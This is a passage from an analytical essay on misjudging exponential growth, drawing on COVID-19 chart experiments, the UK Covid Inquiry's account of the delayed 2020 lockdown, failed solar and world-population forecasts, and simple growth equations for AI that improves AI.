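Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, found the opposite. They showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of the country's COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020 and asked in which of two periods the number had increased more. Of those who saw a linear axis, 84 per cent answered correctly, compared with 41 per cent of those who saw a logarithmic one. The participants then predicted the total for one week later. Their predictions fell within a statistically plausible range 41 per cent of the time with the linear axis and 30 per cent with the logarithmic one. Predictions made with the logarithmic axis were too high on average.

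Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is my visualization better than yours?* that such studies disagree because they set different tasks. They gave 95 Lithuanian students a chart of daily cases in three countries, with either a linear or a logarithmic axis. Students who saw the linear axis were much better at reading a value off the chart (86 per cent correct, against 42 per cent). Those who saw the logarithmic axis were better at judging which of two countries a third would come to resemble (96 per cent, against 60 per cent). When the students had to predict a number, they went too low with the linear axis and too high with the logarithmic one.

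This explains much of the conflict, but Romano and colleagues' participants did worse with logarithmic axes even when they made predictions. One likely reason is that growth in US deaths had slowed. If deaths had doubled every three days, as cases had in March, the total would have risen from 39,014 to nearly 200,000 in a week, but it rose to 54,256. A display that leads people to predict higher numbers makes their predictions more accurate while growth continues at its earlier rate, but can make them less accurate once growth has slowed.

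The studies also disagree about whether the axis changes political opinions. Romano and colleagues report that people who saw the linear axis wanted businesses to stay closed about two weeks longer, yet were less in favour of closing them in the first place. These differences appear only after statistical adjustments for other answers, including how well people understood the chart, and the axis had affected that understanding. A plain comparison of the two randomly chosen groups shows no clear difference on either question. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) reports no difference among 2,500 Canadians, even between people who saw a chart and people who saw none. But 54 per cent of the Canadians gave the confinement rules the highest possible support, which left little room for a chart to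 raise it. The axis clearly affects what people read off a chart, but there is little good evidence that it changes which policies they want.

An adviser can also present growth as plain numbers instead of a graph. *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) describes a March 2020 experiment in which 334 people from 43 countries saw three weekly case counts from real outbreaks in unnamed places and were paid for accurate predictions of the next two weeks. In the later phase of these outbreaks, the actual counts averaged 17,450 and then 55,934, while the median predictions were 9,500 and 18,000. People who saw plain numbers underestimated significantly less than people who saw a graph. Much older research also found that people do even worse with graphs of exponential growth than with tables.

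Banerjee and colleagues also found that people in countries with at least 1,000 cases underestimated growth more than people in countries with fewer than 100. The researchers could not explain this, and the countries differ in many other ways. Still, the finding counts against the hope, raised by the experiments with Israelis used to high inflation, that living through exponential growth quickly teaches people to judge it.

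A short lesson may help more. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed their students two slides explaining the chart they had just used, then repeated the questions. With the linear axis, the share who picked the right country for comparison rose from about 60 to 93 per cent. The lesson on reading a logarithmic axis mainly helped the computer science students, whose correct answers on one question rose from 35 to 89 per cent, while those of language students rose only from 50 to 58 per cent. The two groups had done about equally badly before the lesson, so mathematical education seems to have helped people learn from an explanation more than it helped them avoid the mistake.

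The lesson probably accounts for only part of this improvement. The students answered the same questions about the same data a few minutes later, and their new charts had extra labels and gridlines. No group answered twice without the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions and data again.

### What carries over to a briefing

Several of these remedies take almost no effort if a decision-maker already has a sound growth figure. An adviser can state the doubling time, list the value after each doubling and say when the quantity will reach a level that matters. Suppose again that AI systems can handle one-hour tasks today. They would reach 64-hour tasks in two years if the length doubles every four months, and in three and a half years if it doubles every seven. A minister can compare that 18-month difference with the time it takes to pass a law. The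 Swiss results also suggest working out both projections before judging how much a change of pace matters. A logarithmic chart needs a short explanation, preferably with the plain numbers beside it.

Warnings might not work as well for AI. Lammers and colleagues thought that their participants learned because the virus threatened them and filled the news. An official who regards AI self-improvement as remote may pay less attention. The participants also answered within minutes of receiving the help, so these experiments don't show whether anyone would remember it later.

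A bigger limitation is that participants hardly ever had to decide whether the growth would last. In almost all of these experiments, researchers described or showed them a process that was exponential, or close to it, and they could get the correct answer by extending it. A German student who followed the advice perfectly would have reached 1.6 million even if the outbreak had been about to level off.

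An adviser who tells a minister that some measure of AI doubles every four months is assuming that growth is exponential. Listing the doublings makes that assumption easier to understand, but no more likely to be right. It may also make the assumption more persuasive, since the stepwise estimates in the study by Lammers and colleagues raised support for restrictions as well as the predicted number of cases. The adviser could also show a projection in which growth slows and levels off, but none of these researchers tested how people decide when they see both projections.

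## How governments read doubling infections in early 2020

Unlike the participants in most of the experiments, governments in early 2020 had to estimate the growth rate themselves, from incomplete counts of a new disease, and then decide whether to close much of the country. The United Kingdom's decisions are unusually well documented because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry questioned the people involved and published many of their papers. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, which covers its November 2025 report on political decision-making, describes the response of the UK's four governments as repeatedly "too little, too late".

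### From the first meeting to the lockdown

Ministers got most of their scientific advice from SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which first met about the virus on 22 January 2020. SPI-M-O, its subgroup of epidemic modellers, supplied most of the projections. One of the modellers' papers, dated 3 February and listed in the government's *SAGE meetings, February 2020* (2022), already discussed measures that might delay a UK outbreak. This led to little action for weeks, and Hallett later called February "a lost month", according to Dawn's *UK Covid probe faults ‘lack of urgency’ for ‘thousands of deaths’*.

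In the *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), dated 2 March, SPI-M-O's modellers judged it highly likely that the virus was already spreading within the UK. Ten days later, the official count was still only 590 cases and 10 deaths. The minutes of the *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus*, held on 16 March, record the advisers' estimates that there might really be 5,000 to 10,000 new cases a day, with "great uncertainty", and that cases might be doubling every five to six days. That day the government advised people to isolate if they were ill, quarantine with their households and keep their distance from others, but did not make this compulsory.

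Two days later SAGE still considered a doubling time of five to seven days reasonable. But SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), dated 20 March, reported that intensive-care cases were doubling every three to five days. SPI-M-O thought London would very likely run out of intensive-care capacity by the end of the month, even if new measures began that day. The *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020), from 23 March, put the doubling time for intensive-care patients at three to four days. That evening the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a mandatory lockdown.

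Later modelling suggested that infections had been doubling about every three days since late February. Confirmed cases had already suggested similar growth, rising from 590 on 12 March to 1,950 on 17 March, which implies a doubling time of just under three days. But confirmed cases depend on how many people are tested and which ones, so the advisers had some reason to distrust them. Intensive-care figures were more reliable, but because patients usually become critically ill some time after infection, they showed the growth rate only after the epidemic had grown further.

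Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that he and other members of SAGE had changed their minds about the growth rate over the weekend of 14 and 15 March. But according to the blog julesandjames (2023), there is no evidence that SAGE called for urgent, strict action from 16 March. Another 2023 post on the blog dates the three-day estimate to 23 March, based on the minutes.

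The minutes support the blog on the doubling time, because after that weekend SAGE still estimated it at five days or more. They are less reliable on how alarmed the scientists were, because they recorded an agreed position and left out dissent, and because Vallance also briefed Johnson in person. The inquiry found that by 13 March it was clear there were several times as many cases as previously estimated. This could have greatly alarmed the advisers without changing their estimate of the growth rate.

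### What waiting cost

If infections double every *T* days, a delay of *d* days multiplies them by 2^(*d*/*T*). The table gives the result for a doubling time of three days and for the low and high ends of SAGE's 16 March estimate.

| Length of delay | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 5 days | Doubling every 6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 7 days | 5 times | 2.6 times | 2.2 times |
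| 9 days | 8 times | 3.5 times | 2.8 times |
| 14 days | 25 times | 7 times | 5 times |
| 21 days | 128 times | 18 times | 11 times |

The lockdown came nine days after 14 March, when Vallance says opinion began to change. If cases doubled every three days, they would have multiplied by eight in that time. A minister who calculated correctly from SAGE's figure would have expected them to roughly triple. The true increase was probably less than eightfold, because people began to change their behaviour before the lockdown, especially after the advice of 16 March.

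Underestimating the current number of infections has the same effect as losing time. If there are four times as many infections as officials believe, and infections double every three days, the epidemic is six days further along than they think. Officials who underestimate both the number of infections and their growth, as the UK's did, can therefore act much too late even if they understand compounding.

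Governments also have to allow for the time a measure takes to work. SPI-M-O's modellers expected any new measure to take two to three weeks to affect intensive-care admissions. In two weeks, cases would multiply by seven if they doubled every five days and by 25 if they doubled every three days, so a measure introduced while hospitals still looked half empty could come too late to keep them from overflowing.

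### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The doctors' association BMA's news article *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* gives this as a 48 per cent reduction, which implies that about 48,000 people died in the first wave.

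Researchers usually make such estimates by fitting a model of transmission to the recorded epidemic, then running it again with an earlier lockdown. If infections had doubled every three days throughout the extra week, starting a week earlier would have cut them by about 80 per cent. The estimated 48 per cent reduction corresponds to slightly less than one doubling in that week. The difference makes sense if the advice of 16 March and people's own caution had already slowed the spread considerably.

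*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026), a GB News article, attributes the modelling to Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. It also reports a complaint by Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. Neither side is neutral, since Ferguson's university had supplied models to the government during the epidemic and Heneghan was among the critics of restrictions whom Boris Johnson consulted in September 2020.

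The complaint about precision is fair. The inquiry's summary estimates preventable deaths as a single number with no range, though nobody can observe what would have happened after a lockdown on 16 March. The more the epidemic had slowed by itself before 23 March, the fewer deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented. It is much harder to argue that the week's delay did no harm, since infections were still rising.

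In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, the chair, Hallett, argues that if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. At the least, the government would have had time to find out whether they worked. As it was, infections were doubling every three days, and the government could not wait two or three weeks for hospital figures to show the effect.

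### The prime minister and the graphs

Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that when there were 590 reported cases and 10 deaths, people could not conceive how quickly exponential growth would turn such small numbers into very large ones. He was trying to explain the growth to ministers, and his account is close to what psychologists found in the laboratory.

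The second volume of the inquiry's report, *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025), quotes notes that Vallance wrote in the evenings during the pandemic. On 4 May he described Johnson, the prime minister, as "clearly bamboozled" after a meeting about schools. On 11 June he wrote that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". On 22 July he wrote that the "PM struggled with the whole concept of doubling times … just couldn't get it."

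Vallance told the inquiry he did not think Johnson's difficulty was unique. Helen MacNamara, then a senior official in the Cabinet Office, said many ministers were not confident they could understand technical material. Johnson praised Vallance and Whitty for presenting the science in a useful way, which suggests he may not have known how much he did not understand.

But the note about doubling times dates from July, four months after the March lockdown. If Johnson still did not understand the concept then, he presumably ordered the lockdown without understanding it, because his advisers told him clearly enough that it was necessary. His confusion may have made him slower to accept their advice.

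A better grasp of the mathematics would not have been enough either. Suppose that on 12 March a prime minister who was excellent at mental arithmetic had used the doubling time that SAGE gave four days later. He would have forecast that ten deaths would become between 320 and 640 in 30 days. With a doubling time of three days, he would have forecast about 10,000. The UK's count of hospital deaths passed 10,000 on 12 April. Most of the gap between those forecasts comes from the advisers' growth rate, which a layman had little means of correcting. Vallance and Whitty were also describing events in which their own advice was open to criticism, and they look better if the problem was confused ministers rather than a wrong doubling time.

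### Other reasons to wait

The inquiry emphasizes missing information. Limited testing and surveillance hid how far the virus had spread, while the Department of Health and Social Care gave misleading assurances and many people believed the UK was well prepared. In mid-March the country could process about 6,000 tests a day, when SAGE thought there might be 5,000 to 10,000 new infections a day. Even if officials had known whom to test, they might not have had enough tests to check each newly infected person once.

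The shortage of tests limited what the government could do as well as what it knew. Health services can contain a small outbreak by finding infected people and tracing their contacts, but no part of the UK had the standing capacity to do this on a large scale. Public Health England, the agency responsible, had a 2019/20 budget of £287 million, which Hallett compares with the £37 billion the government later allocated to NHS Test and Trace. By the time the threat was obvious, ministers had few options left that did not restrict everyone.

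Some people in and around government had a different reason to hold back. They worried about "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions and stop obeying them. Given that assumption, even a minister who understood exponential growth perfectly could have concluded that it made sense to save restrictions for the worst weeks. Hallett found a lack of accountability for this advice, partly because several teams of behavioural specialists worked separately. Compliance with the first lockdown turned out to be high.

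Ministers also had no reliable estimate of the economic cost of a lockdown. The Treasury had no existing model of how a pandemic would affect the economy, and Clare Lombardelli, its chief economic adviser, said that it produced no estimate of the jobs or economic activity that would be lost with or without a lockdown. John Edmunds, one of the epidemic modellers, told the inquiry that in early March they spent less time on lockdowns than they should have because he had not been sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. Politicians, in turn, were unlikely to ask seriously about a policy that the scientists had barely modelled.

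All of these explanations applied in March, which makes them hard to separate. The second wave is a better test. By the autumn of 2020 the government had large-scale testing and months of data, but it still acted late. The inquiry found that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or avoided the national lockdown that England entered on 5 November. A Treasury briefing for the chancellor in September advised him to "push back strongly" against a circuit breaker and called its effects "catastrophic", but contained no analysis of what would happen to the economy without one.

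Vallance testified that the UK had acted too slowly in March and had made similar mistakes later in the year, the BBC's Jim Reed reported. Johnson's difficulty with doubling times could have contributed in both cases. But the Welsh government, under a different leader, received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions and did not begin its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures that autumn, and its cases grew more gradually. So neither poor data nor Johnson's difficulty with graphs can explain the whole pattern. The immediate harm from restrictions, weighed against deaths that were still only a forecast, probably explains a good part of it.

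### Taiwan acted before there was a curve

Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak started, on 31 December 2019. It activated its central epidemic command centre on 20 January, the day before it confirmed its first case. It had no national lockdown in 2020 and recorded seven deaths from the disease that year, in a population of more than 23 million.

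On 31 December, Taiwanese officials reacted to reports of an unexplained pneumonia. They had no growth curve yet, so their early response does not show that they understood exponential growth better. The SARS epidemic of 2003 had caught Taiwan badly prepared, and it had strengthened its institutions afterwards. Officials knew from recent experience which early signs mattered and already had plans for responding, so they did not have to wait for an agreed doubling time. Taiwan is also an island and could control arrivals more easily than many countries, although the UK is mostly an island too.

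Reacting to early signs will produce some false alarms. Taiwan could accept that because checking passengers on a few flights costs very little compared with closing a country. The UK waited until only expensive measures were likely to work, and those require much stronger evidence. The same trade-off would apply to a government watching AI speed up its own development, except that no country has lived through an intelligence explosion and built its plans around the experience.

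### Forecasts that looked too high

The UK underestimated growth in March, but in the autumn its modellers were criticised for numbers that were too high. They had drafted "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which describe the worst that could realistically happen if the government took no countermeasures. The government publicly used these scenarios to help justify the second lockdown. According to Hallett, the press and some politicians attacked the modellers when events did not match the supposed predictions. Ferguson said critics accused modellers of being "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers".

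A forecast describes what will happen, while a scenario describes what would happen under stated conditions. Whitty said that the scenarios "were not presented as predictions", but people often took them that way. If a government announces a lockdown because of a scenario that assumed no lockdown, that assumption no longer holds. The lower death toll that follows cannot show whether the scenario was right. It can also make a successful warning look like a false alarm and leave people less willing to believe the next one.

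Some of the modellers' errors came from the models themselves, which Edmunds called "relatively crude tools". The modellers usually assumed that people's behaviour would stay the same unless a new measure changed it. But people become more careful when they hear that hospitals are filling up, and less careful later. A model that leaves this out will tend to project too many infections when the public is frightened, and critics who pointed out such errors were not necessarily confusing a scenario with a forecast.

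SAGE could have protected its credibility by being more explicit about uncertainty. It only occasionally stated how confident it was in its conclusions, and Whitty said it should have done so more thoroughly from the beginning. Mark Woolhouse, another of the modellers, complained that SAGE emphasised consensus too much, so minority views did not always reach ministers. Agreeing a common position also took up to two days. Hallett thought the delay was worthwhile, although infections that double every three days grow by almost 60 per cent in two days.

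Hallett wants governments to prepare a short training module on core scientific and modelling concepts, for ministers and officials to take at the start of an emergency. It could help them tell a scenario from a forecast, and perhaps help a future prime minister understand doubling times, but they will have the least time to learn at that point.

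## Solar power and world population, two long-run forecasts that failed

Forecasters of solar power and world population had decades, reasonable statistics and no emergency, whereas governments in early 2020 had a few weeks and poor data. The forecasters still misjudged growth badly, in opposite directions. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy governments on energy policy, published scenarios in which yearly solar installations levelled off, but installations kept growing. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois extended the past trend in world population and projected that it would reach infinity in November 2026. The actual population was about 8.3 billion by the autumn of 2026.

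### Solar scenarios that levelled off

The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* includes scenarios that run two decades or more ahead. The table compares solar capacity in the main scenario of three editions with what happened. The figures are in gigawatts (a large nuclear reactor supplies about one) and are rounded because agencies count solar capacity in slightly different ways.

| Edition | Capacity shortly before | Capacity in the scenario | When the world reached it | Average yearly increase in the scenario | Actual increase in the year of publication |
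|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 23 | 240 by 2030 | 2016 | 10 | 7 |
| 2012 | 70 | just over 600 by 2035 | about 2020 | 22 | 30 |
| 2015 | 180 | just over 1,000 by 2040 | 2022 | 33 | 50 |

The 2012 and 2015 scenarios projected that over the next quarter century the world would add less solar capacity per year, on average, than it was already adding when they were published. In 2023 the world added more than 400 gigawatts, over ten times the average in the 2015 scenario. Each edition started from a higher level than the one before because installations had grown, but again projected that they would level off.

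The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. The main scenario in 2012 and 2015 counted only policies that governments had already adopted or announced. Many solar subsidies were due to shrink or expire, and the agency could not assume that governments would replace them. There was also some evidence for a plateau, since installations hardly rose between 2011 and 2012, when several European countries cut their support.

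This defence is fair for any single edition but weaker for the whole series, because the scenarios missed in the same direction year after year. If unpredictable policy had been the only problem, some of the errors should have gone the other way.

British modellers said in 2020 that their worst-case scenarios were not predictions, and that distinction was no easier to maintain in energy policy. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) describes an earlier example. The modellers behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book of computer projections about population and resources, often insisted that their graphs were not predictions. But the book also made blunt statements about the future, and the modellers offered their results as a guide to public policy. Governments that use a scenario for planning are treating it as a forecast, even if its publisher doesn't call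 it one.

The IEA's modellers chose assumptions under which growth stopped compounding. They could calculate compound growth, so this was not the mistake that psychologists found in the laboratory, but a minister reading the forecast would not have seen the difference.

### A formula that reached infinity

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and looked for a curve that fitted them. They arrived at this formula, in which *N* is the number of people and *t* the calendar year:

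*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The formula divides 179 billion by roughly the number of years left until late 2026. In 1960 there were 66.87 years left, which becomes about 64 when raised to the power 0.99, so the formula gives a population of 2.8 billion. The actual population was 3 billion. For 2000 the formula gives 6.9 billion, but the actual figure was just over 6 billion. For 2020 it gives 27 billion, but the actual figure was a little under 8 billion.

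When no years are left, the formula divides by zero and the predicted population becomes infinite. The 0.87 in 2026.87 is the fraction of the year that has passed by 13 November, a Friday in 2026. Naming an exact day was partly showmanship, since the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

Because the exponent is close to 1, the population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. From 1960, the first doubling takes about 33 years, the next about 17, and the next about eight, with infinitely many doublings before the end date. With a year and a half left, the population would have to double in nine months. Demographers pointed out that it cannot double faster than a baby develops (The Week, *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026).

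The formula came from a theory as well as from the data. If each person adds to the population at a constant rate, growth is exponential. Biologists often assume that this rate falls as crowding increases, which produces an S-curve, and fruit flies in milk bottles behave that way. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that people are different because they communicate and form coalitions. A larger population can cooperate better against hunger, disease and other hazards, so its growth rate should rise with its size. If the rate rises in proportion to the population, then

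d*N*/d*t* = *aN*², which gives *N* = 1 / (*a* · (*T* − *t*)),

where *a* is a constant and *T* is the date of the finite-time singularity. Fitting the data put *T* in November 2026. The result does not depend on exact proportionality. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, show that a singularity follows if the growth rate rises with any positive power of the population, however small.

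### Why it fitted the past

The world's population took more than 1,600 years to double from about 300 million to 600 million. It then reached one billion in 1804, two billion in 1927 and three billion in 1960. An exponential curve has a fixed doubling time, so it cannot describe that history. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, compared exponential and super-exponential curves for 1850 to 1965 and found that the exponential fitted worse. A cautious forecaster who allowed for steady compounding but not for acceleration would have underestimated the population for centuries.

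The Illinois formula typically came within about 7 per cent of the 24 estimates. Its inventors also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the method to predict the end date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These calculations show only that earlier data would have led to a similar date. Nobody could check whether the date itself meant anything until it was closer.

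Anyone can repeat the calculation by hand. In *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, Nielsen (2017) points out that plotting 1 divided by the population turns growth of this kind into a falling straight line. Nielsen rejects much of mainstream economic history, but this point is just algebra. The population was two billion in 1927 and three billion in 1960, so the line fell from 1/2 to 1/3 in 33 years. At that pace, it would reach zero 66 years later, in 2026, and the population would become infinite.

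The same sum works for each later pair of milestones:

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Population in the 1960 formula (billions) | Date of infinity, from this milestone and the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | 2026 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.5 | 2016 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | 2039 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.6 | 2059 |
| 2022 | 8 | 37 | 2091 |

In 1974, the latest data pointed to an even earlier doomsday than the formula had predicted. In 1987, the population was still larger than the formula predicted. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) calls the formula's predictions remarkably accurate until around 1993, and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* finds that the population was still above the predicted level in 1994.

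But the yearly growth rate, in the last column, was already falling by 1987. Hüsler and Sornette date its peak to 1964, and Johansen and Sornette put it at 1970. The formula required that rate to keep rising, an assumption that failed at least 25 years before the population fell behind the forecast. Someone who checked only the total population would have kept trusting the formula for most of that time, when they could have seen from the growth rate by the 1980s that something was wrong.

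In 1962 Harold Dorn expected events to discredit the prediction faster than any before it, according to The Week. The formula did fail, but population totals took longer to diverge from it than he expected.

### What happened to births

The growth rate had risen mainly because fewer people died young, not because families were having many more children. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the economic demographer Dean Spears attributes the fall in early deaths to better nutrition, sanitation and the understanding that germs cause disease.

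That kind of growth has a limit, because deaths cannot fall below zero. Parents also tend to have fewer children once most children survive. People moved to cities, where children cost more and earn less than on a farm, and women gained access to education, paid work and contraception. The world's birth rate is now just under half what it was in 1960.

A figure in the 1960 paper should have raised doubts. According to the paper, stopping population growth would have required cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. Births were therefore about twice as numerous as deaths, so even if nobody had died, the growth rate would only have doubled. In the formula, the growth rate doubles by about 1993. Staying on the curve after that would have required a higher birth rate than in 1960, even with no deaths. The theory about cooperation might explain why more children survived, but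 it gave no particular reason for parents to want more of them.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot made a forecast, although they could answer that they had only issued a warning. The line under their title says what will happen *if* population grows as it has for two thousand years, and they asked for control of the birth rate to prevent it. The world then halved the birth rate, as they had recommended. But they also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and that the technology to feed everyone would keep up for at least three more generations. They told the public that its great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

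In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry cited the paper's prediction to a Canadian parliamentary committee in support of pesticides. The paper also contributed to general alarm about overpopulation, which Popular Science links to India's forced sterilisations in the 1970s and China's one-child policy. Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without either.

Johansen and Sornette defend the formula differently. They refitted the curve with data up to 1998 and moved the singularity to 2052, give or take ten years. They argue that singularities never happen in nature, but that one in the curve signals a change to a new regime, and that the population may already have entered the transition. Hüsler and Sornette add that the demographers who ridiculed the 1960 paper had missed this point.

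A singularity does show that a model has to break down. But a forecast based on this is hard to prove wrong, because continued growth would confirm the curve and slower growth would count as the start of the transition. The forecast also gave little help with timing, since the population growth rate began to fall around 1964, more than 60 years before the original date for the singularity.

### Could anyone have known better?

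Past data did not show whether either trend would continue. Solar installations had grown fast for years and kept doing so, while population growth had accelerated for centuries and then stopped accelerating. A forecaster who always extended the curve, or always expected a plateau, would have been wrong about one of the two.

Knowing what drove the growth would have helped more. For solar power, the most important mechanism was learning by doing, the tendency of manufacturers to cut costs as they gain experience. The engineer Theodore Wright described it for aircraft in 1936. Solar panel prices had fallen by about a fifth each time cumulative production doubled, and the IEA itself had published a book on such experience curves in 2000.

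Forecasters who knew about the mechanism could still go wrong, because its effect depends on how much people install. If the price falls by a fifth with each doubling, going from 23 to 240 gigawatts, about 3.4 doublings, cuts it by a little over half. Reaching 1,500 gigawatts, roughly the world total in 2023, takes six doublings and cuts it by about three-quarters. A modeller who assumes few installations therefore gets expensive panels, which then seem to justify the low number, and cheap panels justify a high number in the same way. Panel prices actually fell by around nine-tenths, so the standard learning rate would have underestimated the drop even with the right number of installations.

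A forecaster in 2015 could also have seen that solar power was far from any obvious limit. It supplied only about 1 per cent of the world's electricity, so a shortage of demand would not soon stop its growth. Subsidy cuts or a shortage of power lines or storage could still have stopped it. The mechanism made a plateau in 2015 look unlikely, but nobody could have used it to rule one out or to predict that installations would pass 400 gigawatts in 2023.

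For population, the useful thing to know was the difference between births and deaths, and specialists knew it. Spears says that demographers of the time understood where the growth came from and that there was never any reason to think it would continue at that pace. *Science*, which had published the paper, also printed letters calling it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen is more sympathetic in *Popular Science*. He says that von Foerster described the pattern correctly just as it was ending, and that nobody knew at the time that growth was reaching its peak.

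Demographers had good reason to believe that falling death rates could not speed up population growth forever, so a minister in 1960 could have learned from them that the formula would fail, but not in which decade. The minister would also have had to choose between the demographers' sound argument and the engineers' formula, which fit past data very closely. For the next 30 years, the population totals would have seemed to support the engineers.

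### Do people expect too little growth or assume too much?

In a lecture he gave more than a thousand times, the University of Colorado physicist Albert Bartlett called the failure to understand exponential growth humanity's greatest shortcoming. In his best-known example, bacteria in a bottle double every minute and fill it at noon. The bottle is only 3 per cent full at 11:55, when the coming shortage of space would be easy to miss, and half full at 11:59. Three more bottles would give the bacteria room for only two more minutes of growth.

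Like Bartlett, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that people wrongly expect change to be linear. But Bartlett wanted people to see how soon steady growth runs into a limit, while Kurzweil thinks that new technologies keep moving the limit. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains that Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but holds that its successor then takes over with a steeper one. In his view, these S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth, which he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns.

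The laboratory experiments support the premise, shared by Bartlett and Kurzweil, that people underestimate exponential growth, and the solar scenarios show that an expert body can publish numbers that look like the same mistake. But we can't infer from this premise how long any particular kind of growth will last. Bartlett's example avoids that question by assuming that bacteria double every minute in a bottle of known size. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had no trouble with steep curves, but their population forecast still failed.

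The political scientists Fisher and Severini present the historical case against Kurzweil. They argue that endless exponential growth is an assumption about technology, not a finding from studying it. Predicting from past growth requires assuming that history will keep working the same way, which technical knowledge of today's machines cannot establish. They give the much older example of the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration". He later extended it to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

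Kurzweil's law is also difficult to test. If one technology levels off, he can say its successor has not arrived yet. His long-standing critic Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book, thinks the supposed exponential is the middle of one large S-curve. Kurzweil has replied that they disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. If so, no one can tell from their shared data who is right until the curves level off.

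Fisher and Severini apply the same criticism to Modis. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent of the population. In the United States it is now around 92 per cent. Modis had chosen a quantity with a real maximum, since use can't exceed 100 per cent of the population, and had warned that new data could change the curve, but he still put the ceiling too low. Forecasting that growth must soon stop also relies on an assumption, and the IEA's modellers made a similar mistake with much better data.

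The historical critique is strongest against laws that cover all of technology, because no one can identify what drives the growth or measure whether that driver is weakening. It is weaker against a claim about one product over ten years. A forecaster in 2015 who expected solar power to keep growing could point to falling prices and a tiny market share, and would have had to reconsider if prices had stopped falling. Adams had only the doubling of coal extraction, and he could not have learned from the coal figures that his law did not apply to thought.

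## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

The equation behind the 1960 population forecast belongs to a family that economists now use to model the self-improvement loop. They replace the number of people with *A*, some measure of AI capability, and let the exponent vary:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^*p*

The left side is how fast capability rises, *k* sets the general pace, and *p* determines how much a rise in capability speeds up further progress. If *p* is 0, capability doesn't affect the speed of progress, and growth is linear. If *p* is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress, so growth is exponential. Between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. Above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the speed of progress, and the curve reaches a finite-time singularity. In the population forecast, *p* was about 2.

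Ord is not sure anyone in the field expects capability to actually become infinite. Researchers use the equation because it might describe a long period of growth before something stops it, just as an exponential describes the early part of an S-curve.

### Three curves that start out alike

Suppose *k* is 1, time is measured in years and capability starts at 1. The table shows the results for three similar exponents.

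| Time | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 years | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 years | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 years | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After six months the highest value is 5 per cent above the lowest, a difference that ordinary measurement error could easily hide, but after four years the highest value is 165 times the lowest.

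The doubling times are just as hard to tell apart at first. The first doubling takes 8.9 months with the lowest exponent, 8.3 with the middle one and 7.8 with the highest. With *p* at 0.8, each later doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before. With *p* at 1.2, each one takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years.

As with world population, the growth rate gives an earlier warning than the total. After one year, the rate has risen by 25 per cent with the highest exponent and fallen by 17 per cent with the lowest. But calculating a growth rate means comparing two measurements, each with its own error, so it is also noisier than the total.

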